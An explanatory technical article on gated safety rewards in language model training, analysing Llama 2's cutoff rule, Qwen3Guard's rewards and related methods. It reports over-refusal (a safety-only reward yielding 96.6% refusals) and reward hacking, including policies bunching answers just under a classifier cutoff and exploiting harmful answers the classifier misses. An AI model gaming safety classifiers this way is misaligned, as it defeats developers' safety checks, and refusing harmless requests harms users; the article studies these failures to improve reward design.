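# How language models exploit safety cutoffs in their reward, and why such cutoffs can cause over-refusal

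## What is a reward gate, and why use one?

A reward gate is a rule in language model training that determines which reward an answer receives, based on whether a score passes a cutoff. In safety training, the score usually comes from a classifier that estimates how harmful the answer is. An answer that passes is rewarded for being helpful, while one that fails receives a safety score or a penalty, regardless of how helpful it is. Meta published a fully specified example in 2023 for its chat model Llama 2, and research groups have since published several similar rules.

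Developers adopt such rules because they want a model that helps people but earns no credit for helping with something dangerous. However, training pushes the model to increase its reward, and near a cutoff a tiny change in an answer can change the reward a great deal. The model may learn to favour answers that barely pass. It may refuse harmless requests because a refusal always passes, which is called over-refusal, or it may exploit the classifier's errors by giving harmful answers that it misses. These predictions follow from the incentive alone and don't show that trained models behave this way.

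### How training turns scores into behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often finish with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model samples answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

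The number often comes from a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on pairs of answers, including more than a million comparisons in which Meta's annotators had picked the better of two. The training loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the answer the annotator chose, y₂ is the rejected answer, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, it doesn't fix what a score of 0.15 means in absolute terms, which matters once a rule compares scores with a fixed number. Touvron and colleagues compared the scores with annotators'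 ratings on a seven-point scale and found their models well calibrated overall.

A policy trained for long enough against a reward model can find answers that score well but that people dislike. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The standard way to limit it is to penalise the policy for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. *Llama 2* maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the reference policy's. The penalty is therefore large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives. The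 weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and it was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the larger two.

Llama 2's reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure: sample a group of answers to the same prompt, score them all, and give each answer the advantage

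A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the other rewards in its group, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward.

Best-of-N selection is simpler still. The model generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can do this when serving users, without any training, or can fine-tune the model on the selected answers, which Touvron and colleagues call rejection sampling. They show that the highest reward among the samples rises with N while the median stays the same. Raising N therefore increases the selection pressure, which acts on any flaw in the scoring rule just as reinforcement learning does.

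### A weighted sum and a gate

A developer with one score for helpfulness and another for harm has to combine them into a single reward. The obvious way is a weighted sum, h − λk, where h is the helpfulness score, k is the risk score (a classifier's estimate of how harmful the answer is, higher meaning worse) and λ is a weight. Suppose λ is 2. A cautious answer with h = 0.4 and k = 0 gets a reward of 0.40. A detailed answer with h = 0.95 and k = 0.2 gets 0.55 and wins, because its extra helpfulness outweighs its extra risk. If λ is raised to 3, the detailed answer gets 0.35 and loses. But the same gain in helpfulness would still outweigh any added risk below about 0.18. A larger λ reduces how much risk extra helpfulness can offset, but some risk can always be offset.

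A gate with its cutoff at k = 0.1 treats the two answers differently. The cautious one passes and earns its helpfulness score of 0.4. The detailed one fails and goes to the safety branch, where it might earn −0.2, and it would earn the same −0.2 if it were twice as useful. Safety thus has lexical priority: helpfulness decides only between answers that have passed, as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only between words that share the first. (Whether that is the right priority when harm is a matter of probability is a separate question.)

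A drawback of the gate is that risk does not affect the reward among answers that pass. Two equally helpful answers with risk scores of 0.01 and 0.09 get the same reward, whereas the weighted sum always gives the safer of two equally helpful answers a higher reward.

Practitioners also use gates for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent on a reward with five components. The policy hacked the linear combination of these components, so Verma made the reward depend on the answer being correct. This is one engineer's project, and it is better evidence that summed rewards can be gamed than that gates prevent gaming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter gate for automatically checked tasks. A fixed judge model can review attempts that passed the checks and veto a pass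 before its reward reaches training. If the judge still doesn't respond after retries, the attempt can also count as a failure.

Real rewards often mix the two forms. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a mostly additive reward. It gives up to 1.5 for safety on harmful prompts, up to 0.5 for safety on merely sensitive ones, and a score for compliance on the sensitive ones, and it deducts 0.4 for each fault in how the model looks up its safety rules. These parts can offset one another, but a gate sets the whole reward to zero if the response invents a rule the model never looked up.

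### The Llama 2 reward

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, reasoning that the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model would struggle to serve both. Specialising helped more with helpfulness than with safety. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs and the safety model on 56.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On the safety test set, the safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of pairs and the helpfulness model on 62.8%.

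Two models give two scores for every answer, and the reward needs one number. Write S for the safety score and H for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. S runs in the opposite direction from a risk score, so a high S means a safe answer and an answer fails by scoring too low. The rule in *Llama 2* is:

```
R = S    if the prompt carries a safety tag, or if S < 0.15
R = H    otherwise

reward before the KL penalty = whiten(logit(R))
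```

The logit, ln(R / (1 − R)), undoes the sigmoid by mapping values between 0 and 1 back to the full range of real numbers, so differences near 0 or 1 count for more. Whitening then rescales the results to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Touvron and colleagues say they whiten the scores for stability and a proper balance with the KL penalty.

The formula contains two gates. The prompt gate depends only on the request. Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and on those the safety score is the whole reward, however safe the answer. The answer gate depends on what the policy wrote and applies only to untagged prompts, where any answer with a safety score below 0.15 receives that score as its reward instead of its helpfulness score. The reward therefore jumps at the cutoff only on untagged prompts. On tagged prompts it rises smoothly with the safety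 score, and that score alone determines whether a refusal earns more than a careful, useful answer. The safety score still partly reflected usefulness, because a tenth of the safety model's training mixture was helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues found that this data especially improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

The Llama 2 paper uses a cutoff of 0.15 to filter out unsafe answers and reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, so of every 100 answers scoring below 0.15, about 89 were unsafe and 11 were false alarms. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that get flagged, so the cutoff caught about 55% of them and missed the other 45%.

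In 1,000 answers with the same mix as Meta's safety preference data, where about 44% of answers were unsafe (both answers in 35% of pairs, one of the two in another 18%), the cutoff would flag about 272, 242 of them rightly and 30 wrongly. It would let through 728, of which 198, more than a quarter, would be unsafe. At this setting, then, the cutoff was much better at avoiding false alarms than at catching harm. In ordinary traffic, where unsafe answers are rarer, a smaller share of the answers that pass would be harmful, and a larger share of the flagged answers would be false alarms. The test set also differs from what a policy writes late in training, after many updates against this score.

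The jump itself is easy to compute. The table gives the reward after the logit and before whitening.

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts | After the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untagged | 0.149 | 0.70 | safety | −1.74 |
| untagged | 0.150 | 0.70 | helpfulness | +0.85 |
| untagged | 0.950 | 0.70 | helpfulness | +0.85 |
| untagged | 0.149 | 0.05 | safety | −1.74 |
| untagged | 0.150 | 0.05 | helpfulness | −2.94 |
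| tagged | 0.149 | 0.70 | safety | −1.74 |
| tagged | 0.150 | 0.70 | safety | −1.73 |

For a fairly helpful answer to an untagged prompt, a 0.001 increase in the safety score that crosses the cutoff raises the reward by 2.59 units. Increasing the safety score by another 0.8 adds no further reward. Whitening changes the size of this jump but not its direction. If the logits in a batch had a standard deviation of 2, the jump would shrink to about 1.29.

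In the rows with a helpfulness score of 0.05, passing surprisingly lowers the reward by 1.20 units. The reward is the logit of a number close to 0.15 just below the cutoff and the logit of the helpfulness score H just above it, so crossing the cutoff raises the reward only when H is greater than about 0.15. An answer with a lower H gets a higher reward by narrowly failing than by passing, no matter how safely it passes. The lexical priority in Llama 2 therefore determines which score is used, but it doesn't guarantee that every passing answer outranks every failing one. A rule would need a low ceiling on the safety branch, or a floor under the helpfulness branch, to guarantee that.

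It is unclear how much of Llama 2's behaviour the gate explains. Touvron and colleagues define the gate in their account of PPO, but they used only rejection sampling through the fourth of their five successive versions and added PPO after that. The gated reward was therefore applied to a model that several rounds of rejection sampling had already shaped.

### Safety gates since Llama 2

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, is the closest successor that gives a full formula and a comparison. It presents a safety classifier and uses it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, under two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the classifier labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward is a gate with an extra step. It starts from the score of WorldPM, a separate model that rates helpfulness. The reward is capped at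 −10 if the classifier labels the reasoning or the answer unsafe, and at −5 if the answer is a refusal. Any other answer keeps its helpfulness score. The gate depends on the classifier's verdict rather than a published numerical cutoff.

The results below are percentages for the model answering without visible reasoning. Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, neither of which was used in the training reward, judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals.

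| Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

A reward for safety alone produced a model that refused nearly everything, which is direct evidence for one of the reasons to have a helpfulness branch. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so a high refusal rate is not in itself over-refusal. But if the 96.6% rate covers the whole set, as the description suggests, the model must have refused more than 130 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

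The hybrid reward adds both a reward for helpfulness and a direct penalty for refusals to the guard-only reward. The experiment does not test these changes separately, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. WildGuard classified about 2% of the hybrid model's answers as unsafe, but Qwen3-235B classified more than 13% as unsafe, so it is also uncertain how much harm got past the gate.

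Other published answer gates come from research methods, not from the training of a released flagship model. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an unsafe answer a reward of −1.0 and a safe one +1.25, which rises to +2.50 if the safe answer is also friendly; unsafe answers cannot earn this bonus. Every safe answer therefore scores higher than every unsafe one, which Llama 2's rule did not ensure. *AlphaAlign* (2025) likewise makes the helpfulness reward conditional, and scales it against the other answers in the same group.

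*AUDITPLAN* (2026) instead has the model commit to a plan before answering, and makes the reward depend on both the plan and the answer's safety. A safe answer earns +2.0 with a correct plan and −0.5 with a wrong one, while an unsafe answer earns −2.0 with a correct plan and 0 with a wrong one. This is meant to stop blanket refusal from looking optimal when the model has not recognised the threat. However, when the plan is wrong, the base reward is higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one, which is the same oddity as in Llama 2 but arises in a different way.

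Prompt gates are at least as common in this literature. Guo and colleagues assign each general query to a safety set or a helpfulness set and apply that set's reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts with a moderation model and answers to harmless or ambiguous ones with a general preference model, and finds that this split gives a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using one preference reward for everything. For harmless prompts, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores answers by how far they refuse, from full marks for a helpful reply to zero for a complete refusal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the minimum of several scores for such prompts, so a very safe but useless answer cannot get a high reward. A prompt gate creates no jump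 in reward as an answer's own safety score changes, but it depends on the prompts being sorted correctly.

Instead of a gate, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of zero and so gets no reward, as under a gate. For intermediate safety scores, more helpfulness can make up for less safety, so a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a half-helpful answer with a perfect safety score. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) also uses a graded signal, a safety judge's probability, as a reward for GRPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs in which the rejected answer is either unsafe or an over-refusal, so the balance between the two depends on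 what the reward model learns.

So the fully disclosed safety gates belong to a chat model from 2023, an experiment on a model with 4 billion parameters, and a set of research methods. OpenAI's account covers GPT-5 but not the company's later models. Meta's formula doesn't show how it trained its later models either, and the Qwen experiment doesn't show how Alibaba trains its large ones. None of these publications shows whether the rewards used to train the leading commercial models of 2026 include a safety gate. A model's refusals don't show this either, because a product reward, a preference model, or fine-tuning on examples of refusal can also produce them.

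## What does training do to answers near the cutoff?

The jump in reward at a cutoff makes failing answers rarer. It moves passing answers towards the cutoff only if helpfulness rises with risk, so that the riskiest passing answer earns the most reward. Both results follow from a standard formula for the policy that training is meant to produce. Published work does not appear to include the score distributions needed to tell whether real language models' answers cluster near a safety cutoff.

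### The policy that training aims at

For a fixed prompt, write π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of answer y and R(y) for the reward of that answer. The training objective, average reward minus the KL penalty with weight β, is highest for the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. A shorter proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also shows that there is only one optimum. For any policy q, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so only q = π* reaches the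 maximum. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language model fine-tuning, where researchers largely found it again on their own.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z. Training therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward/β). If an answer just past the cutoff earns J less than its neighbour on the passing side, training makes it exp(J/β) times less likely relative to that neighbour. With J = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 20.

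With the settings Meta used for Llama 2, a jump of 1.29 after whitening and a β of 0.01 would give a factor of about 10⁵⁶. No training run gets near such an optimum, and Meta ran PPO for only 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The formula shows which way training pushes the model and how that push depends on the reward, but not how far a particular run will move the model.

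Repeated rounds of training add to the pressure if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k, so ten rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05. This equivalence applies only to the optimum, so it can't explain why, in the paper's experiments, resetting the reference policy gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β did.

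### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy's answers to some prompt have risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cutoff is 0.5. An answer below the cutoff earns a reward equal to its risk score, which stands for helpfulness that rises with risk. An answer above the cutoff earns −1. After training, the density of passing answers at risk k is proportional to exp(k/β), and the share of them with risk between 0.4 and 0.5 is

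(e^(0.5/β) − e^(0.4/β)) / (e^(0.5/β) − 1).

| | Answers that fail | Passing answers with risk 0.4–0.5 | Mean risk of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 20% | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 7.3% | 29% | 0.29 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.15% | 43% | 0.34 |
| β = 0.05 | under one in a trillion | 86% | 0.45 |

Passing answers pile up near the cutoff, and their density falls by a factor of e each time the distance from the cutoff increases by β divided by the slope of helpfulness. With a slope of 1 and β = 0.05, about 63% of passing answers lie within 0.05 of the cutoff.

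If every passing answer instead earns 0.4, whatever its risk, the reward still jumps at 0.5 and failing answers still become rare. But the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same number, so the share of them with risk between 0.4 and 0.5 stays at 20% for any β. If helpfulness falls as risk rises, passing answers gather near zero risk.

Without the gate, but with the same slope, the reward equals the risk score all the way up to 1. At β = 0.05, 86% of answers then end up with risk above 0.9, and only 0.004% fall between 0.4 and 0.5. The slope in helpfulness pushes answers towards higher risk, and the gate stops them at 0.5.

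Real answers with the same risk score differ in helpfulness, so training multiplies the density at risk k by the average of exp(h/β) over the reference policy's answers at that risk, where h is helpfulness. If h has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of this average is m/β + s²/(2β²), so the spread of helpfulness matters as well as the mean. Suppose cautious answers and answers near the cutoff have the same mean helpfulness, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the cautious answers and 0.2 for those near the cutoff. At β = 0.5, training raises the probability of the answers near the cutoff by only 6% relative to the cautious ones. At β = 0.05, it raises it by a factor of about 400. Answers can therefore pile up near the cutoff even when the typical risky answer is no more helpful than the typical cautious one, as long as the best risky answers are more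 helpful than the best cautious ones.

With a linear penalty on risk instead of a cutoff, an answer whose helpfulness and risk both equal k gets a reward of k − λk, or (1 − λ)k. Answers drift towards a risk of 1 if λ is below 1 and towards 0 if λ is above 1. At β = 0.05, 63% of answers end up with a risk above 0.9 when λ = 0.5, and 63% end up below 0.1 when λ = 1.5. The share of answers between 0.4 and 0.5 falls from 10% before training to 0.4% when λ = 0.5 and 1.2% when λ = 1.5, and no value of λ makes answers collect in that range.

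This depends on helpfulness rising in a straight line with risk. If helpfulness levels off as risk grows, a penalty can produce a peak in the density of answers at the risk level where a small increase in risk raises helpfulness by λ times that increase. The peak moves when λ changes, and the density falls gradually on both sides of it, whereas a gate produces a sharp drop on one side.

### How a policy learns from a jump

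Reinforcement learning can train a neural network on a reward that jumps at a cutoff, even though networks learn by following slopes and the reward has no slope at the jump. This works because the update doesn't differentiate the reward. A basic update averages R(y) · ∇log π(y) over sampled answers. The derivative applies to the policy's log-probability, which changes smoothly with the network's weights, and the reward is just a number that multiplies it. If two sampled answers fall on either side of the cutoff, with risk scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the update favours the first over the second, regardless of how the reward changes between those scores.

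If the reward records only whether an answer passes the cutoff, a group of sampled answers provides a training signal in GRPO only when it contains both passes and failures. With eight answers per prompt, each passing with probability p, a group contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.99. *Jev-as-a-Reward* measured how often groups carried no signal while training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety judge's verdicts. When the reward was 1 for a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts carried no signal. When the reward was 1 minus the harm probability, 70–75% carried none.

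A gate with a helpfulness branch doesn't lose its signal in this way, because eight passing answers still differ in helpfulness. GRPO may even strengthen the push towards the cutoff as failures become rare. One group from the worked example has seven passing answers, with rewards from 0.15 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05, and one failing answer at −1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the failing answer an advantage of about −2.6, the riskiest passing answer about +0.7 and the safest passing answer about +0.03.

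If a passing answer that earns 0.10 replaces the failing one, the answer at 0.45 has an advantage of +1.5 and the one at 0.15 has −1.1, so the gap between them grows from about 0.7 to 2.6. The updates mostly train the policy to stay below the cutoff while failures are common, then push it much more strongly towards riskier passing answers once failures are rare. The formula with a fixed β doesn't capture this change, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty from group to group.

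### Conditions for bunching

Answers bunch near the cutoff only if, among those that pass, the riskier ones tend to be more helpful. This depends partly on the prompt. More detail can make an answer about a dangerous chemical both more useful and more harmful, while more detail in an answer about a cake recipe makes it more useful without adding risk.

What happens near the cutoff also depends on which model scores helpfulness. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each of 714 adversarial prompts, they sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, discarded those with a safety score below 0.95 from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and kept the remaining answer with the highest reward. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

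With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When Wachi and colleagues used another reward model, Skywork, with the same candidates and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. Selecting harder for helpfulness can therefore make the passing answers more or less harmful, depending on the reward model. The experiment does not test whether answers bunch near the cutoff, because it measured harm with a second classifier and did not measure distance from the cutoff.

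A policy also needs fine control over the risk score to pile its answers up just below the cutoff. Suppose training can adjust the average score, but individual answers are normally distributed around it. In the worked example, raising the average slightly raises the reward by the same amount, but it also makes an answer more likely to cross the cutoff and lose about 1.5. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the expected reward, ignoring the KL penalty, is highest when the average is about 0.03 below the cutoff. That distance grows to about 0.11 for a standard deviation of 0.05 and 0.19 for 0.10. With poorer control, the pile therefore sits farther below the cutoff and is more spread out.

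Another obstacle is that classifiers give few intermediate scores. On 1,609 responses with human labels, only 19.4% of the harm probabilities from the judge in *Jev-as-a-Reward* fell between 0.07 and 0.93. If those were spread evenly, the range from 0.4 to 0.5 would hold about 2% of the responses. The optimal policy can only multiply the probability of answers that the reference policy already gives, so at moderate values of β, answers in this range would remain rare. At a low enough β, the exponential factor can outweigh their initial rarity.

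Finally, the classifier has to stay the same for answers to pile up near the cutoff. The pile forms at one value on that classifier's scale, so if the developer updates the classifier, the same answers may fall on both sides of the new cutoff. If the score of a given answer varies at random, the average reward falls gradually around the cutoff, much as it would under a smoothed gate.

In the study of the Jev judge, two versions of the judge reached the same verdict on 98.2–99.3% of the items in each dataset. Most of these items probably had scores far from the 0.5 cutoff, where a small change in score doesn't flip the verdict. Agreement would probably be lower among answers bunched near the cutoff.

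### Evidence from constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers who train simulated robots have worked with numerical safety limits for longer, and they publish the costs of their final policies. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym at OpenAI in 2019. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes the suite as having three kinds of agent, tasks such as reaching a goal or pressing a button, and hazards to avoid. *ActSafe* (2024) reports that the original work set a cost limit of 25 per episode, and uses the same limit. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) still uses 25, and calls a policy safe when its average cost over 128 episodes is below that limit.

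Most of this research limits the average cost. The usual method maximises reward minus λ times cost. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, while the average is below it. At an exact optimum, either λ is zero and the limit makes no difference, or the average cost equals the limit. So when more reward requires more cost, the average should settle exactly at the limit.

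A limit on average risk has a different effect from bunching, as the worked example shows. If we replace the gate with a rule that the average risk may not exceed 0.5, the optimum has λ = 1, which cancels the reward for risk entirely. The answers stay spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them exceed 0.5. Lowering the limit to 0.25 still leaves about 14% of answers above 0.5, because safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average, whereas the gate applies to each answer separately.

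In experiments, trained policies often end up far from the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the final average cost of several algorithms on 26 single-agent tasks, as a multiple of the limit. PPO without a constraint ended between 1.3 and 38 times the limit. The table gives counts for three constrained algorithms. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag adjust λ as described above, and CPO restricts each update so that it approximately respects the limit.

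| Algorithm | Tasks above the limit | Tasks within 10% of the limit | Tasks below half the limit | Median cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 7 | 2 | 11 | 0.77 |
| TRPO-Lag | 14 | 6 | 2 | 1.03 |
| CPO | 12 | 2 | 7 | 0.82 |

Only 10 of these 78 results lie within 10% of the limit. The constraint clearly lowers costs, and for TRPO-Lag the median is close to the predicted value, but individual policies scatter widely around it. One cause is that λ adjusts late, so cost swings above and below the limit. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lag spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did, and that a controller designed to damp these swings reduced the number of episodes far above it. Some policies also have low costs because they learned very little. On one pushing task, for example, PPO-Lag had zero cost and a negative reward.

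CRPO, a baseline algorithm in *CRAX*, is closer to a gate. It takes a step that improves reward when the policy's estimated expected cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces cost otherwise. But because it uses the expected cost, it still doesn't treat each episode separately.

Other work aims for a limit that holds in every episode. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) distinguishes constraints on average cost from constraints that must hold with probability one. When cost can't be negative, an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for this reason.

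*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit from the usual 25 to zero, and methods that adjust λ then failed to reach a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Costs can't fall just below a limit of zero, so these experiments couldn't have shown bunching there. Overall, research on constrained reinforcement learning modestly supports the idea that average costs move towards a limit, but it provides little information about the effect of a cutoff on each answer.

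### Score distributions from language models

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that Safe RLHF, which trains a language model with separate reward and cost models, limits the expected cost of the model's answers. *BeaverTails* (2023) plots the cost scores of Alpaca-7B before and after this training. The whole distribution shifts towards lower cost, and the reward scores shift upwards. These results are consistent with a penalty with an adjustable weight, but they don't test a cutoff applied to each answer.

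*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, reports that a Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers in a comparison, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. If that result holds generally, such a model's cutoff between safe and unsafe is far from where people would draw it, and a cluster of answers near the cutoff would be weak evidence about real harm.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* uses a pass-or-fail reward that applies a cutoff to each answer at a harm probability of 0.5. But the study tracks harmful answers that the judge passed with at least 93% confidence, so their scores lie below 0.07. These answers exploit the judge's failure to detect harm far from the cutoff, which is a different effect from answers collecting just under it. For harmful prompts, every answer that passed the check also received the same reward, so under this formula answers should not collect just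 under 0.5.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, report more reward hacking at what they call decision boundaries. They trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, and for a model with two billion parameters, the rate of reward hacking rose from 42.6% to 48.1% when the data were ambiguous. However, the boundary in that experiment is between requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. An ambiguous request can lead to an answer with any risk score, so the answer need not be near a safety cutoff.

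Bunching at a safety cutoff is therefore a derived prediction for language models and not yet an observed result.

### How to test for an excess at the cutoff

Economists have a method for detecting this kind of pile. A tax notch is an income at which the total tax bill jumps, so someone who earns slightly more takes home less. People who can adjust their reported income therefore have a reason to stay just below the notch. Kleven and Waseem developed the standard test in a 2013 paper using Pakistani tax records. The researcher counts taxpayers in narrow income bands and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the notch. The curve estimates how many people would be in each band without the notch. The surplus over the curve just below the notch measures bunching, and the shortfall just above the notch shows where those people would otherwise have been. The number of taxpayers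 who remain just above the notch indicates how many people can't adjust their income or don't notice the notch.

The same count would work for classifier scores, with some changes. Economists have to infer what would have happened without the notch, but a developer can train a comparison policy on the same prompts and helpfulness score with no gate. Comparing against the reference policy is not enough, because training can shift scores for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. In the worked example at β = 0.5, 10% of the reference policy's answers have classifier scores between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 8% after training without the gate and 27% after training with it. A stronger test would train two gated policies with different cutoffs, say 0.4 and 0.5, and check whether the pile moves with the cutoff, as it should if the gate causes it.

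To test whether training exploits the cutoff, look for a surplus of passing answers that grows towards it. A sudden drop in density at the cutoff is not sufficient evidence, because any effective gate makes failing answers rare, even when helpfulness is flat and passing answers haven't moved. In the tax case, the surplus below the cutoff matches the shortfall above it. We shouldn't expect that here, because training may replace a failing answer with a refusal, whose risk score is close to zero. It would therefore make sense to count refusals separately.

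The drop is still useful for checking the theory. Comparing its size with the same point in the reference policy's scores gives an estimate of exp(J/β). Since the jump J is known from the reward, we can solve for an effective β, then use it with the measured slope of helpfulness to predict the width of the pile. If the observed pile is much wider, the policy probably lacks fine control over its score. If there is no pile despite a clear slope, the formula does not describe that training run well.

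Rescoring the same answers with a second classifier would help explain a pile of answers near the cutoff. If the second classifier also rates the policy's answers as riskier than the comparison policy's, the gate has probably led to riskier answers. If it doesn't, the policy may have learned something peculiar to the first classifier.

Such a test wouldn't need an unusual amount of data. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of answers that fall in a narrow strip, at three standard errors, would take about 4,400 independent answers from each policy. Each training run in the Jev study produced 76,800 answers, about 40% of them to harmful prompts. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the effective number of independent answers is smaller, and the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole prompts, as that study did for its own measures.

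## When does refusing a harmless request earn more reward?

A model can also learn to pass a safety cutoff by refusing to answer, because almost any safety classifier passes a refusal. For a harmless request, refusing earns more than answering when the chance that the classifier wrongly flags the answer exceeds a limit. That limit depends on the rewards for a helpful answer, a flagged answer and a refusal, and under plausible settings it can be as low as 6%. Small models trained on school mathematics behaved roughly as this rule predicts. Models trained with safety rewards that favour refusal have also refused a great deal, but those experiments didn't test a numerical limit.

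### The refusal rule

Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns h if the classifier passes it and −L if the classifier flags it, which happens with probability p. A refusal always passes and earns r₀. The expected reward for answering is (1 − p)h − pL, or h − p(h + L), so refusing earns more when

p > (h − r₀) / (h + L)

| Helpful answer, h | Penalty if flagged, L | Refusal, r₀ | Refusing pays when p exceeds |
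|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 72% |

A tenfold penalty on flagged answers lowers the limit on how often the classifier can wrongly flag harmless answers before refusing earns more reward. Scoring refusals almost as highly as good answers lowers this limit by exactly the same amount. Either change can make refusing earn more even if the classifier gets no worse. A penalty on refusals raises the limit.

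For comparison, the precision and recall that Meta published for Llama 2's cutoff imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of safe answers. The rate is probably higher for answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

The rule also applies to the rewards published in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Under the guard-only reward, a refusal earns as much as any other safe answer, so the limit is zero and refusing earns more on average whenever an answer might be flagged. The hybrid reward caps flagged answers at −10 and refusals at −5. If they earn exactly those amounts, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0 earns more on average than a refusal when p is below 50%. The limit rises to 67% for a score of 5 and falls to 29% for a score of −3.

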